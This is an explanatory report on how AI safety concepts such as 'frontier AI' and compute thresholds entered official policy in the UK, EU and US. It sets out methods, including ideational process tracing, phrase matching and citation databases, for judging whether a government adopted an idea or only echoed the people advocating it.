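# How AI safety concepts entered official policy documents, and how to tell adoption from advocacy

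## What it means for a safety concept to enter official policy

Since 2023, governments have started using a small set of terms for the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Terms such as *frontier model*, *dangerous capability*, *systemic risk* and *compute threshold* now appear in statutes, executive orders, summit declarations and ministers' speeches. Researchers, companies or (for systemic risk) financial regulators used these terms first, and many of the people who promoted them wanted governments to act on them. The choice of term matters because legislators have to specify which systems a law covers. According to LawAI's literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, for example, "general-purpose AI" is a core category of the European Union's AI Act, and the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in 2023 focused on "frontier AI models".

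The UK case shows how hard it is to infer influence from a text. In July 2023 Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a blog post about a white paper they had written with others. The post defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that might have capabilities dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". On 7 September the UK's technology department renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, a research team inside government, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The same day, *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), an article on the technology news site UKTN, gave a definition of frontier AI in quotation marks that matched GovAI's word for word. Nerlich's *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on a University of Nottingham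 blog, attributed the definition to the government's announcement.

The sentence that makes this look like borrowing is missing from the press release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce* refers only to "systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". A written ministerial statement to the UK Parliament repeated the phrase. UKTN named no source for its quotation, so an official may have given reporters the sentence, or a reporter may have looked up the term and found GovAI's post. By the end of the month, the government had published a different definition that did not mention danger.

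UKTN's sentence shares twenty identical words with GovAI's, too many to be a coincidence, so whoever supplied it took it from GovAI, directly or at second hand. The government's own text shares only five words, "public safety and global security", which anyone writing about security might produce. Borrowing is still the more likely explanation, because the government used them beside the same new term two months later.

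Neither match explains why the department changed the taskforce's focus. The prime minister had announced the taskforce and its £100 million in April, three months before GovAI's post. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, justified the new name by saying that a system that gets better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. Officials could have learned about these threats from GovAI, from AI companies or from their own security advisers. Calling the idea GovAI's is also imprecise, because the white paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

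### Models, training compute and FLOP

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write computer code. The usual examples are large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The EU AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model*, which in practice covers mostly the same systems. The drafters defined it by performance, as a model that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The UK government wrote in 2023 that frontier AI consists of general-purpose models, "most often foundation models". The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, is also about "general-purpose AI".

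*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform while training a model, that is, while adjusting the many billions of numbers (parameters) that determine its output. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) Researchers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

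training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to pose systemic risk.

### Term, definition, frame and threshold

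The appearance of the term "frontier AI" in an official document is, by itself, weak evidence that any of the document's ideas came from AI safety research. Nerlich found the term in a March 2018 China Daily report, in which China's science minister spoke of training experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". He was referring to cutting-edge research, not to danger.

A *definition* states the conditions for a term to apply, and small differences in those conditions include or exclude many systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two meanings of "frontier". In the first, a frontier model is among the most advanced of its time, so it stops being one as better models arrive. The second is used in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), where a model that could do severe harm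 remains a frontier model however many better ones exist.

When four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, they defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this relative definition covers no model already on sale. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected that month to "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, instead uses "match or exceed", which includes the leading models of the day, though Strait's complaint about a moving target still applies.

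A *frame* is a way of describing an issue that makes one problem seem important and some remedies seem fitting. A government can adopt a frame without adopting the definition that came with it. The UK government left danger out of its definition of frontier AI, but it confined the summit's main business to misuse (such as in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. It referred misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, criticised that selection and listed deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy among the priorities he would have added. The summit's focus shows that the UK kept GovAI's concern with danger, which a comparison of the definitions alone would miss.

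A *threshold* is a number that decides which cases count. Officials cannot apply the term "highly capable" without further judgement. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, from ORCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, proposes training compute as the first measure, on the grounds that it correlates strongly with performance. Because compute is only a proxy, the threshold may include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, so a government can adopt it without achieving the definition's purpose.

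### Three grades of adoption

"The government adopted the concept" can describe very different events. The grading below is this report's own, not an established scale.

- *Adoption of a term*: an official document contains the word, whatever its author means by it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence".
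- *Adoption of a definition*: an official document contains the word with the content that an earlier source gave it. In its summit glossary the UK government defined "foundation model" in the words of a Stanford research centre, which it named.
- *Adoption in a rule*: the concept decides who has a duty, a power or a budget. Under the EU AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission.

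Trump's order is an unusually clear case of policy adopting a term without its technical meaning. Superintelligence technically means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, as the marketing scholar Jean-Pierre Dubé noted in remarks included in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The order's definition, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, instead matches the one federal law already gives "artificial intelligence", which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition covers even a program that recommends films. A further definition may follow, since Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

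Some cases fall between grades. The concept had some influence on how the UK taskforce spent its money, but not on how much it had. The £100 million came under the taskforce's old name, before the concept was added, so the budget and the new name are weaker evidence of adoption in a rule than they might seem. In September, the department changed the order of work, putting research on the risks of frontier AI first and leaving the taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capabilities, for the coming months.

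### What each kind of document commits its author to

An official document is a text issued in the name of a government, legislature or international body. Among such texts, a speech commits its author least. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, released remarks he was to make to a parliamentary committee, in which he linked the advance of "frontier AI models" to "huge risks". Opponents can quote these remarks back at him, but no company or agency is required to act on them.

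A discussion paper can define a term exactly without committing anyone to a policy. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) is marked "Not a statement of government policy", yet it relies on "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI. A companion government paper on capabilities and risks limits the same definition to "the purposes of the Summit". Whether a document states government policy also depends on who wrote it. Hogarth's progress report is labelled "Independent report", although his taskforce was part of the technology department. Parliamentary committees cannot speak for the government, though they can criticise it.

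A declaration commits its signatories politically, and usually only to words that all of them could accept. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes a joint statement on frontier AI that the leaders of Norway and Finland initiated in September 2026. Its 22 signatories at that point called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN member states to explore an international institution that would convene governments when models crossed "capability thresholds". Exploring an institution is much less than founding one, and the thresholds had no numbers attached.

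Executive orders bind only the executive branch. Trump's order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, limited the name change to "non-statutory documents" and exempted existing regulations and contracts. A later president can also revoke an order by signing another. In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which ended a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

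A statute can impose duties on companies, courts can enforce it, and it stays in force until a legislature changes it. Britain has put little AI safety policy into statute. In September 2023 the technology department announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce "deep access" to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. Although Britain had put "frontier AI" at the centre of a world summit, it still relied on the companies' consent for this access.

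A document's legal force and its grade of adoption have to be judged separately. Trump's order has legal force, but the term it uses has almost no content, while the British discussion papers contain a careful definition despite having no legal force.

### From the papers of 2023 to the laws of 2025 and 2026

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber offence and weapons design. The white paper on frontier AI regulation followed on 6 July, the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July and the renamed British taskforce in September. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. In May 2025, *Automated Decision Systems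 and Frontier Models*, by California State Assembly staff, briefed legislators on "cutting-edge" models. California enacted a law on frontier AI that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The international texts of 2026 include the second International AI Safety Report, in February, and the leaders' joint statement, in September.

### Two questions

For each concept, we need to find out whether the idea shaped the decision and whether it would have done so without people promoting it. The answers can differ. Suppose British officials changed the taskforce's focus because GovAI's argument persuaded them. The idea then shaped the decision, but the same officials might have reached the same view a few months later from a company briefing or the release of a stronger model, in which case the promotion only saved time. Or suppose ministers had already settled on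 national-security risks and wanted a name for them. Researchers then supplied a word that didn't affect any decision.

GovAI clearly sought the attention of governments. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) answered a White House request for advice on 7 July 2023, the day after the white paper appeared. This shows that GovAI engaged in advocacy, but not that the advocacy was necessary. The British texts of September 2023 would read the same whichever of these accounts is true, so the evidence has to come from what officials believed beforehand, whom they heard from and in what order. Political scientists collect and test such evidence using a method called ideational process tracing.

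## How ideational process tracing separates an idea from its advocates

Process tracing means following a single decision step by step to find out what produced it. Ideational process tracing means doing this to find out whether the decision-makers' ideas affected what they chose. The political scientist Alan Jacobs set out eight tests for this in a 2014 book chapter, *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, with examples from pensions, tariffs and arms control. He designed them to distinguish the influence of ideas from that of material interests, and distinguishing an idea's influence from that of the people promoting it takes a further step.

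### What makes an explanation ideational

Jacobs calls an explanation of a choice ideational if the content of people's beliefs or values affects what they choose, and those beliefs or values don't come entirely from the material features of the choice. Material features include the money, votes or military strength at stake and the options that institutions and technology leave open. Without the second condition, nearly every theory of politics would count as ideational, since even a politician who cares only about re-election acts on beliefs about what wins votes.

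This example is adapted from an earlier working paper, *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* (Jacobs, 2011). Suppose two governments choose different budgets. If unemployment is high in one country and low in the other, and both finance ministers respond sensibly, the explanation is material. If unemployment is the same in both but the ministers disagree about whether spending reduces it, the explanation is ideational, provided that something other than the present economy, such as their training, led them to disagree.

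A researcher therefore has three things to establish:

- the decision-makers held the idea;
- the idea had a source outside the material circumstances of the choice, which political scientists call *exogeneity*;
- the decision-makers applied the idea to this choice.

Applying ideational process tracing to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce would mean showing that officials believed highly capable models could become dangerous, and that this belief led them to change the taskforce's focus. It would also mean showing that they didn't hold the belief merely because it suited a government about to host a summit.

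### Why this is difficult

Politicians' statements are the easiest evidence to find, but they are biased. Politicians have good reason to present self-interested decisions as good policy, both at the time and in their memoirs, so a researcher who believes them will overrate the influence of ideas. Even honest recollections can mislead. In the working paper, Jacobs cites the psychology of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. A politician who supports a measure only to keep her seat may come to believe in it after defending it for a year. If an interviewer then asks why she supported it, she will sincerely give a reason she acquired afterwards.

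Another difficulty is that reasoning takes place inside people's heads. An official can read a paper and change her mind without leaving any trace, whereas lobbying and bargaining involve meetings, letters and votes that a researcher may be able to find.

Ideas and interests also tend to favor the same choice. Jacobs gives the example of socially conservative members of the US Congress, who usually hold conservative views and represent conservative voters. Their votes fit their beliefs and their electoral interests equally well. The two overlap because voters try to elect people who agree with them.

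### How much a test can prove

Political scientists use the term *hoop test* for a test that an explanation should almost certainly pass if it is true. Failing is strong evidence against the explanation, but passing only means it could still be true. A *smoking gun* is evidence that strongly supports an explanation because it would be hard to account for otherwise, though not finding it proves little.

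The reasoning is Bayesian, and one can write it as

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the idea mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not).

Suppose a historian gives even odds that an idea influenced a cabinet (the numbers here are invented). If full transcripts of the cabinet's discussions survive, she might expect to find the idea in them with 90% probability if it had influence and 30% if it did not. Finding no mention multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, which lowers the probability of influence from 50% to about 12%. If only a few letters survive, the chances of a mention might be 20% if the idea had influence and 10% if it did not. Finding no mention then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the probability only to 47%. The absence of an idea from a thin record is therefore almost worthless as evidence. This seriously limits the study of decisions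 about AI made since 2023, because governments rarely release their internal papers so soon.

### What officials said in private, and what they never mentioned

If an idea shaped a decision, officials should have used it when they argued among themselves. Private records are better evidence of this than speeches, because officials trying to work out the best policy together have less reason to disguise their thinking. Yuen Foong Khong used minutes and correspondence to study American decisions on the Vietnam War, and found that senior officials repeatedly reasoned from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and from the Korean War.

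What officials fail to mention can be just as informative. In 1889 Germany designed the world's first public pension scheme. Officials thought of it as insurance, and in private they made the arguments an insurance company would make about building up a fund. Jacobs found no record of anyone asking whether a future government might spend the fund on something else. In other countries, where policymakers thought of pensions as redistribution, they often raised this danger. It was real in Germany too, where politicians used up the fund for other purposes within 30 years.

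It is more likely that the insurance analogy drew everyone's attention away from the danger than that they kept quiet about it for tactical reasons. The transcripts were fairly complete and covered several bodies, and some participants would have strengthened their own case by raising the danger. If they had thought of it, they would probably have said so.

When the record is this good, failing to find the idea in it is strong evidence that the idea did not influence the decision. Finding the idea is weaker evidence that it did, because ministers also try to win over colleagues in private, and whoever keeps the minutes may leave out the less flattering motives. An influential idea may also go unrecorded, because people seldom state a belief that everyone in the room shares.

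### Stability, sequence and disagreement

If politicians sincerely believe in an idea, they should keep acting on it when their interests change, and the more the pressures on them change, the stronger the test. Judith Goldstein's study of more than a century of American trade policy includes such a case. In the decades after the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept reducing tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened sharply and well-organised industries lobbied for protection. If politicians had changed their arguments whenever the economic pressures changed, their belief in free trade would look like an excuse.

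The weakness of this test is that something other than the idea may also have stayed the same. Some theories also predict that people learn from failure. Peter Hall found that British policymakers kept to Keynesian economics through most of the 1970s, despite poor results, and abandoned it after repeated failures that Keynesian theory could not explain. In this case, a change of policy supports the claim that ideas mattered. A researcher who would accept either persistence or change as confirmation isn't testing the claim, so she has to specify in advance how much failure should change a believer's mind. The AI concepts also have little policy history to test. Goldstein had a century of tariffs to compare, while "frontier AI" has been in British policy only since 2023.

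A researcher can also trace the order of events within a single decision to find when officials dropped an alternative and who was involved by then. In 1925 the British government chose to pay pensions out of current taxes instead of building up a fund. This was the popular option because it kept early contributions low and paid large pensions soon. Ministers, who had to win elections, had first proposed a fund. A committee of civil servants rejected it because they thought politicians could not be trusted to leave the money alone, and there is no sign that anyone considered it again. This sequence counts against the obvious explanation, that the government was seeking votes, because the people who removed the unpopular option had the least interest in votes.

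However, people can anticipate each other's decisions, which weakens any argument from sequence. The civil servants may have rejected the plan because they expected ministers to drop it later. Jacobs considers this unlikely because the plan was the ministers' own.

Differences among participants may be the most decisive evidence. If people with the same interests take different positions, and those positions match the ideas or experiences they have encountered, interests alone cannot explain the disagreement. Andrew Bennett applied this test to Soviet and Russian military interventions. The Russian army as an organisation stood to gain resources from a war in Chechnya, yet officers who had served in the failed intervention in Afghanistan were among the war's fiercest opponents in the military. If they had supported it as readily as other officers did, this would have undermined Bennett's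 claim that they had learned from Afghanistan. The test requires knowing what people thought, not just what they said, and ruling out other differences between the groups, such as age or rank.

### Where the idea came from and how it reached officials

An idea that came from outside the decision should normally have an earlier source. Hall showed that before British policy changed, monetarism was already well established among American economists, and British think tanks and journalists had taken it up. An idea with no such history is usually a poor explanation for the decision, although a leader may occasionally act on an original thought she never wrote down.

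Passing this test proves little, because officials may choose whichever available idea justifies what they already want, which Jacobs calls cherry-picking. GovAI's definition of frontier AI passes easily, since it came before the taskforce's new name. This shows little more than that GovAI didn't copy the government.

The idea must also have reached the decision-makers in time. Erik Bleich traced how Labour politicians in Britain visited North America, studied its laws, and so learned to treat racism as a problem of discrimination, with civil penalties as the remedy. If the record is good and researchers find no route by which the idea reached officials, the explanation fails. Finding a route shows only that officials had the opportunity to be persuaded.

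Cases where an idea did not reach policymakers are useful here. In the working paper, Jacobs describes Goldstein's finding that free-trade theory was well established in American economics departments by the end of the 19th century. But economists had little contact with government, members of Congress found their models inaccessible and uninteresting, and the theory did not influence trade policy. Policy became more liberal only in the following century, after economics had entered the core university curriculum and graduates had begun to popularise the theory. This suggests that the idea had to reach politicians for policy to change, though the evidence is only a correlation, and much else changed over those decades.

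Sometimes an idea enters government through a *carrier*, someone known to hold the idea who moves into a post from which they can affect decisions. Margaret Weir used carriers to explain why the United States adopted Keynesian economic policies earlier than Britain but less durably. American presidents fill many government posts with outsiders, so Keynesian economists got in quickly during the 1930s. But they also lost their posts easily, and authority was too scattered for them to coordinate policy. In Britain, career officials at the Treasury controlled economic policy and kept newcomers out until the Second World War, when the government brought in Keynes and other economists to help run the war economy. The Treasury's rigid structure then protected the Keynesians who stayed, and their ideas dominated British economic policy for about 30 years.

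If policy changes when an idea's carriers arrive and weakens when they leave, the idea is a more plausible cause. The main weakness of this test is that politicians may appoint experts to justify a decision they have already made, in which case the experts' arrival does not explain it. The same doubt applies to the AI researchers who have entered government since 2023. Carriers appointed for this reason can still influence later decisions if they stay after the politicians leave.

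### Whether the decision fits the idea

The remaining test is whether the content of the decision fits the belief. Policymakers who really held a belief should have designed a measure that would work if the belief were true. Jacobs illustrates this with George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, which the administration promoted partly as a stimulus for a slowing economy. Many of the cuts took effect only after a long delay, and most went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend the extra money. Someone whose main aim was a quick stimulus would not have designed them that way.

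The most informative provisions are those that require a sacrifice, because a policymaker has little reason to make one for an idea she doesn't believe in. Alastair Iain Johnston used this reasoning to study why China became more cooperative on arms control. Many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes or taken part in training programmes with American arms-control organisations, much of it before the policy changed, so they had encountered the new ideas. But Johnston found that China mostly joined agreements that required little sacrifice from its military and stayed out of those that would have imposed substantial, binding limits. He concluded that the new ideas had not caused the change, though the training programmes alone would have suggested that they had.

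A measure can fit an idea poorly even when people involved in the decision believed the idea, because most political decisions are compromises. The parts that don't fit may be concessions made to win someone else's support. One can check whether those parts match the demands of someone who could have blocked the measure.

### The objection that nobody can observe a belief

A sceptic could still object that researchers using this method infer what people thought from documents, appointments and laws, and never observe the beliefs themselves. On this view, interests are the better explanation because researchers can measure them.

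Jacobs accepts that beliefs are unusually hard to measure but argues that claims about them can still be tested. Such a claim has implications for what people say, when they say it, whom they have met and what they agree to, and these implications can turn out to be false, as they did in Johnston's study. Jacobs doesn't claim that any single test is conclusive. He also argues that ignoring ideas makes findings about interests less reliable. Because ideas and interests often point the same way, a study that measures only interests may attribute the effects of ideas to interests, a problem known as omitted variable bias.

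This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs cannot be studied at all, but it helps less where records are missing, and it does not explain how a belief produces a choice. In *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, Yee (1996) argued that tracing the steps officials took to reach a decision does not show how their beliefs led them to take those steps. He criticised Khong in particular for inferring that the Korean analogy led American officials to choose moderate military options in Vietnam. Fear of a nuclear war with China and the Soviet Union, and reluctance to mobilise the reserves, might have been enough to produce the same choices. The German pension study is less open to this criticism because it tests a specific psychological mechanism (the analogy directs attention) as well as whether the analogy matches the policy.

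Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, also noted that process tracing has difficulty showing how much an idea mattered, because following one course of events reveals little about what would have happened without the idea. His solution was to look for disagreement among people in nearly identical circumstances. For example, two French diplomats in 1950 might have similar backgrounds and party sympathies and work in the same office, but one wants a supranational federation with Germany and the other wants an informal partnership with Britain. They face the same pressures, so their ideas are the likely reason for the difference, and the two positions show how far French policy could have varied.

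Individual disagreement need not affect what a government does, so Parsons also had to explain why one view won. French politicians were divided, within parties as well as between them, over whether Europe should have a supranational community, a looser confederation or traditional diplomacy. As an extreme case, suppose that they split into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
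|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Community | Confederation | Diplomacy |
| Group B | Confederation | Diplomacy | Community |
| Group C | Diplomacy | Community | Confederation |

Suppose two thirds of those voting prefer a community to a confederation, two thirds prefer a confederation to diplomacy, and two thirds prefer diplomacy to a community. Each option loses to one of the others, so a leader who controls the order of votes can get whichever one she wants. The real divisions were less symmetrical, but Parsons argues that French leaders had similar freedom, especially when they could offer concessions on other issues. Leaders who believed in a supranational community used that freedom to build majorities, which led to the European Economic Community.

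### Would it have happened without the advocates?

In Parsons's case, the main advocates of the idea were the people in charge. His evidence that their beliefs mattered is strong, but it doesn't show whether a group outside government could have mattered as much, or whether the outcome would have been the same without such a group. Jacobs's tests concern what decision-makers would have chosen without the belief. To assess the effect of advocacy, we also need to consider what would have happened if nobody had promoted the idea to them.

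The tests of origins and transmission can even mislead on this point. Jacobs observes that the source of an idea is usually easy to find, because people who want to change policy publish and spread their views. A security adviser who gives a minister the same idea in conversation leaves much less evidence. A well-documented route from a research institute to a ministry may therefore reflect how well the institute publicises its work rather than how much the ministry needed that work.

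Combining the two questions gives four cases, illustrated here with invented examples. Suppose a ministry starts requiring AI developers to test whether new models can help someone make a biological weapon.

- *Idea decisive, advocacy needed.* The minister had treated AI as a matter of industrial policy until researchers from an institute explained how a model might guide a novice through laboratory work. None of her officials had considered this, and nobody else was about to raise it. She ordered the tests because the argument convinced her.
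- *Idea decisive, advocacy not needed.* The same argument from the same institute convinced her. But her own biosecurity advisers had already written a memo making the argument, and it reached her a week later.
- *Idea not decisive, advocacy needed.* The minister doubted that a model could help anyone make a weapon. A company that already ran such tests offered to build a data centre if she imposed them on its competitors, and she wanted the jobs. Without the offer she would have done nothing.
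- *Idea not decisive, advocacy not needed.* A large trading partner had made the tests a condition of selling AI products there, and domestic companies wanted a single set of rules. The minister would have copied whatever rule the partner had. She quoted the institute's report in her speech because it gave her a better reason than trade.

In all four cases, the public might see the same report, the same speech about biological weapons and the same rule. Private papers could show whether the minister believed the argument. They would be less useful for deciding whether she needed the institute, since the archive will not contain memos that others would have written if the institute had not made the argument first. Better evidence on advocacy comes from finding out who else held the idea, how close they were to the minister, and what comparable governments did where nobody was campaigning.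 Comparisons between governments need care because governments copy each other. In the trade example, the institute may have persuaded the trading partner, in which case it was important, but to the partner's decision.

The historical cases suggest that an idea may need a route into government but not a campaign to promote it. Free-trade theory reached American politicians largely through university teaching. Keynesians entered the British Treasury because of a war. Both ideas had supporters, but their persistence isn't enough to explain why the ideas succeeded when they did.

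A claim that advocates were needed should specify whether they were needed for the policy itself or only for a word, a number or a date. Without GovAI, for example, the British government might still have turned its taskforce to the risks of advanced AI but given the taskforce a different name.

### How governments use research

Much of the advocacy for AI safety concepts has taken the form of research, and studies of how officials use research commonly distinguish three kinds of use. *Instrumental* use means acting directly on a finding, for example by adopting a test that a paper recommends. *Conceptual* use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, without leading to any particular decision. *Symbolic* use means citing research to justify a position that officials hold for other reasons, or pointing to a study in progress as a reason not to act yet.

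The American sociologist Carol Weiss did much to establish that conceptual use matters. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes her 1977 argument that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". The three-way division is simpler than Weiss's own account in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), which describes seven ways of thinking about research use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the assumption that a policymaker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it to a decision. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* adds *process* use, in which people change how they think by taking part in research. For example, an official who helps to test AI models might start thinking in terms of dangerous capabilities without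 reading the paper that proposed the concept.

The political scientist Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), divides the symbolic use of research into two functions. The *legitimising* function is to show that an organisation is competent to make decisions in its field, and the *substantiating* function is to support a particular position in a dispute. A new government body that recruits well-known scientists may be trying to show its competence, in which case their findings may matter less than their reputation.

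Instrumental and conceptual use both imply that the idea affected officials' thinking, while symbolic use implies that they acted for other reasons. But symbolic use can still affect the outcome. A minister who wants a rule for commercial reasons may need a respectable report to win over her colleagues, and if it convinces them, the idea was decisive for them but not for her.

Conceptual use is the hardest to connect to particular advocates. Officials pick up a way of seeing a problem from briefings, newspapers, conferences and each other, often over several years, and may not remember where they first came across it. Removing any one advocate might not have changed the policy, even if removing all of them would have.

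## What words, citations and numbers in official texts can prove

Officials may forget where they first encountered an idea, but the texts they publish are dated and searchable. A researcher tracing a concept usually starts with the earliest documents that use the term. She then looks for phrases that official texts share with earlier ones, compares definitions and checks what the official texts cite. If she has thousands of documents, she can also use a topic model, which sorts text by subject. These methods provide evidence for two of Jacobs's tests, whether the idea had an earlier source and whether it could have reached officials in time, but they reveal much less about whether officials believed it.

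### The earliest use of a term

The earliest known use of a term shows only that the term existed by that date. A search can miss older uses in paywalled reports or conversations. First-use searches are therefore better at ruling sources out than at identifying them. If a ministry used a term in March and an institute first published it in a paper in June, the ministry did not get it from the published paper, although it may have seen a draft.

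Searches also return the same word with another meaning. Counting Nerlich's 2018 example of "frontier AI", which was about cutting-edge research, would date the term's arrival in official speech five years too early. Searches can also miss an idea because the document uses another word for it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by using eight search terms, including "frontier model", "general purpose AI" and "large language model", to find US federal dockets on AI. (A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information.) They got 208 results. After reading the introductions, they kept the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response.

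The list of search terms left out "foundation model". The search probably missed few dockets as a result, because a docket on foundation models would almost certainly contain "AI" as well. The same omission would badly damage a search for the origins of the frontier model concept.

### Shared phrases

Text matching means searching two documents for runs of words they share. The longer and rarer the run, the less likely it is that two people wrote it independently, so UKTN's twenty words are better evidence than the government's five.

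Software can score the similarity of whole texts. Tran and colleagues used one such score to remove form letters from their collection. It counts the characters one would have to insert or delete to turn text A into text B:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

Turning "capable models" (14 characters) into "highly capable models" (21 characters) takes seven insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 7/35 = 0.80. Tran and colleagues treated comments in the same docket as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.90.

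The score measures only wording. Adding "not" to a long paragraph reverses what it requires but barely changes the score. The change from "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definitions of frontier AI would also have little effect. Paraphrase causes the opposite error, because the software will find no match when an official restates a paper's argument in her own words.

A match also doesn't show who copied from whom. Two of the comments that Tran and colleagues removed came from an animation artist and a small-business owner. Both introduced themselves as "an everyday American" and made the same complaint about AI companies in almost the same sentences. Most likely neither had read the other's comment and both had filled in a campaign's template. Dates don't help here, because the earlier comment would look like the source.

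Governments can also have a common source. *Topics as Outcomes*, a study of bills introduced in US state legislatures, examines federal grants, which pay states to adopt policies that match federal priorities. Two states that want the same grant may write similar bills even if neither has looked at the other's. Before concluding that one government borrowed from another, a researcher has to check whether a third text or party could account for the similarity.

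### Comparing definitions

A reader can compare two definitions by listing the conditions in each and checking which appear in both. This can show that two terms describe the same idea, as with "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model". It can also show that a term's meaning has changed, as when the UK government left danger out of its definition of "frontier AI".

The weakness is that someone has to decide whether two phrases describe the same condition. For example, "highly capable" and "most advanced" could be counted as one condition or two. A sensible precaution is to have several people code the definitions separately and to report how often they agree.

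Similar definitions can also arise independently, because legislators in different countries face the same problem and talk to the same kinds of experts. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes *convergence*, in which policies become more alike, from *diffusion*, in which one government's policy affects another's. Comparing definitions can show convergence, but a researcher also needs evidence of contact between the governments to show diffusion.

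Counting how often a term appears in official texts can overstate its advocates' influence, because agencies can use the term without making the changes advocates want. Activists in the United States, for example, developed the concept of environmental justice to describe how pollution falls most heavily on poor and minority communities, and federal agencies took up the term. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which follows the concept through agency rules, found that agencies rarely addressed it in ways activists accepted. In a random sample of 182 rulemaking processes, frontline community groups were among the organisations least likely to get the changes they asked for.

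### How Overton finds citations

Researchers who want to know which papers governments cite often use Overton, a searchable index of policy documents launched in 2019. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the software searches a document's full text for strings that resemble references. It extracts details such as the title, source and year, then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a matching DOI (a permanent identifier). For references to other policy documents, it searches Overton's own index.

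In June 2025 Overton, a database of policy documents, held about 17.5 million documents. Murat and colleagues could confirm a scholarly reference in only 7.7% of them, and 10.6% contained a reference to another policy document. A few documents account for many of the references, including one with 14,633 scholarly references. Since most policy documents cite no research, a missing citation to a particular paper is almost no evidence that officials didn't use it. This is especially true of statutes, which rarely have a bibliography.

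Overton's definition of a policy document is also much broader than this report's definition of an official document. It covers texts written mainly for or by policymakers and published by an organisation that focuses on policy. Of the 2,534 sources that Murat and colleagues counted, 1,244 were think tanks and 1,136 were governments, although governments supplied 85.7% of the documents and think tanks only 6.0%. If an AI safety institute reports that its paper has ten policy citations, all ten could come from other institutes. Anyone using Overton to trace adoption should filter out think tanks and then read the remaining passages.

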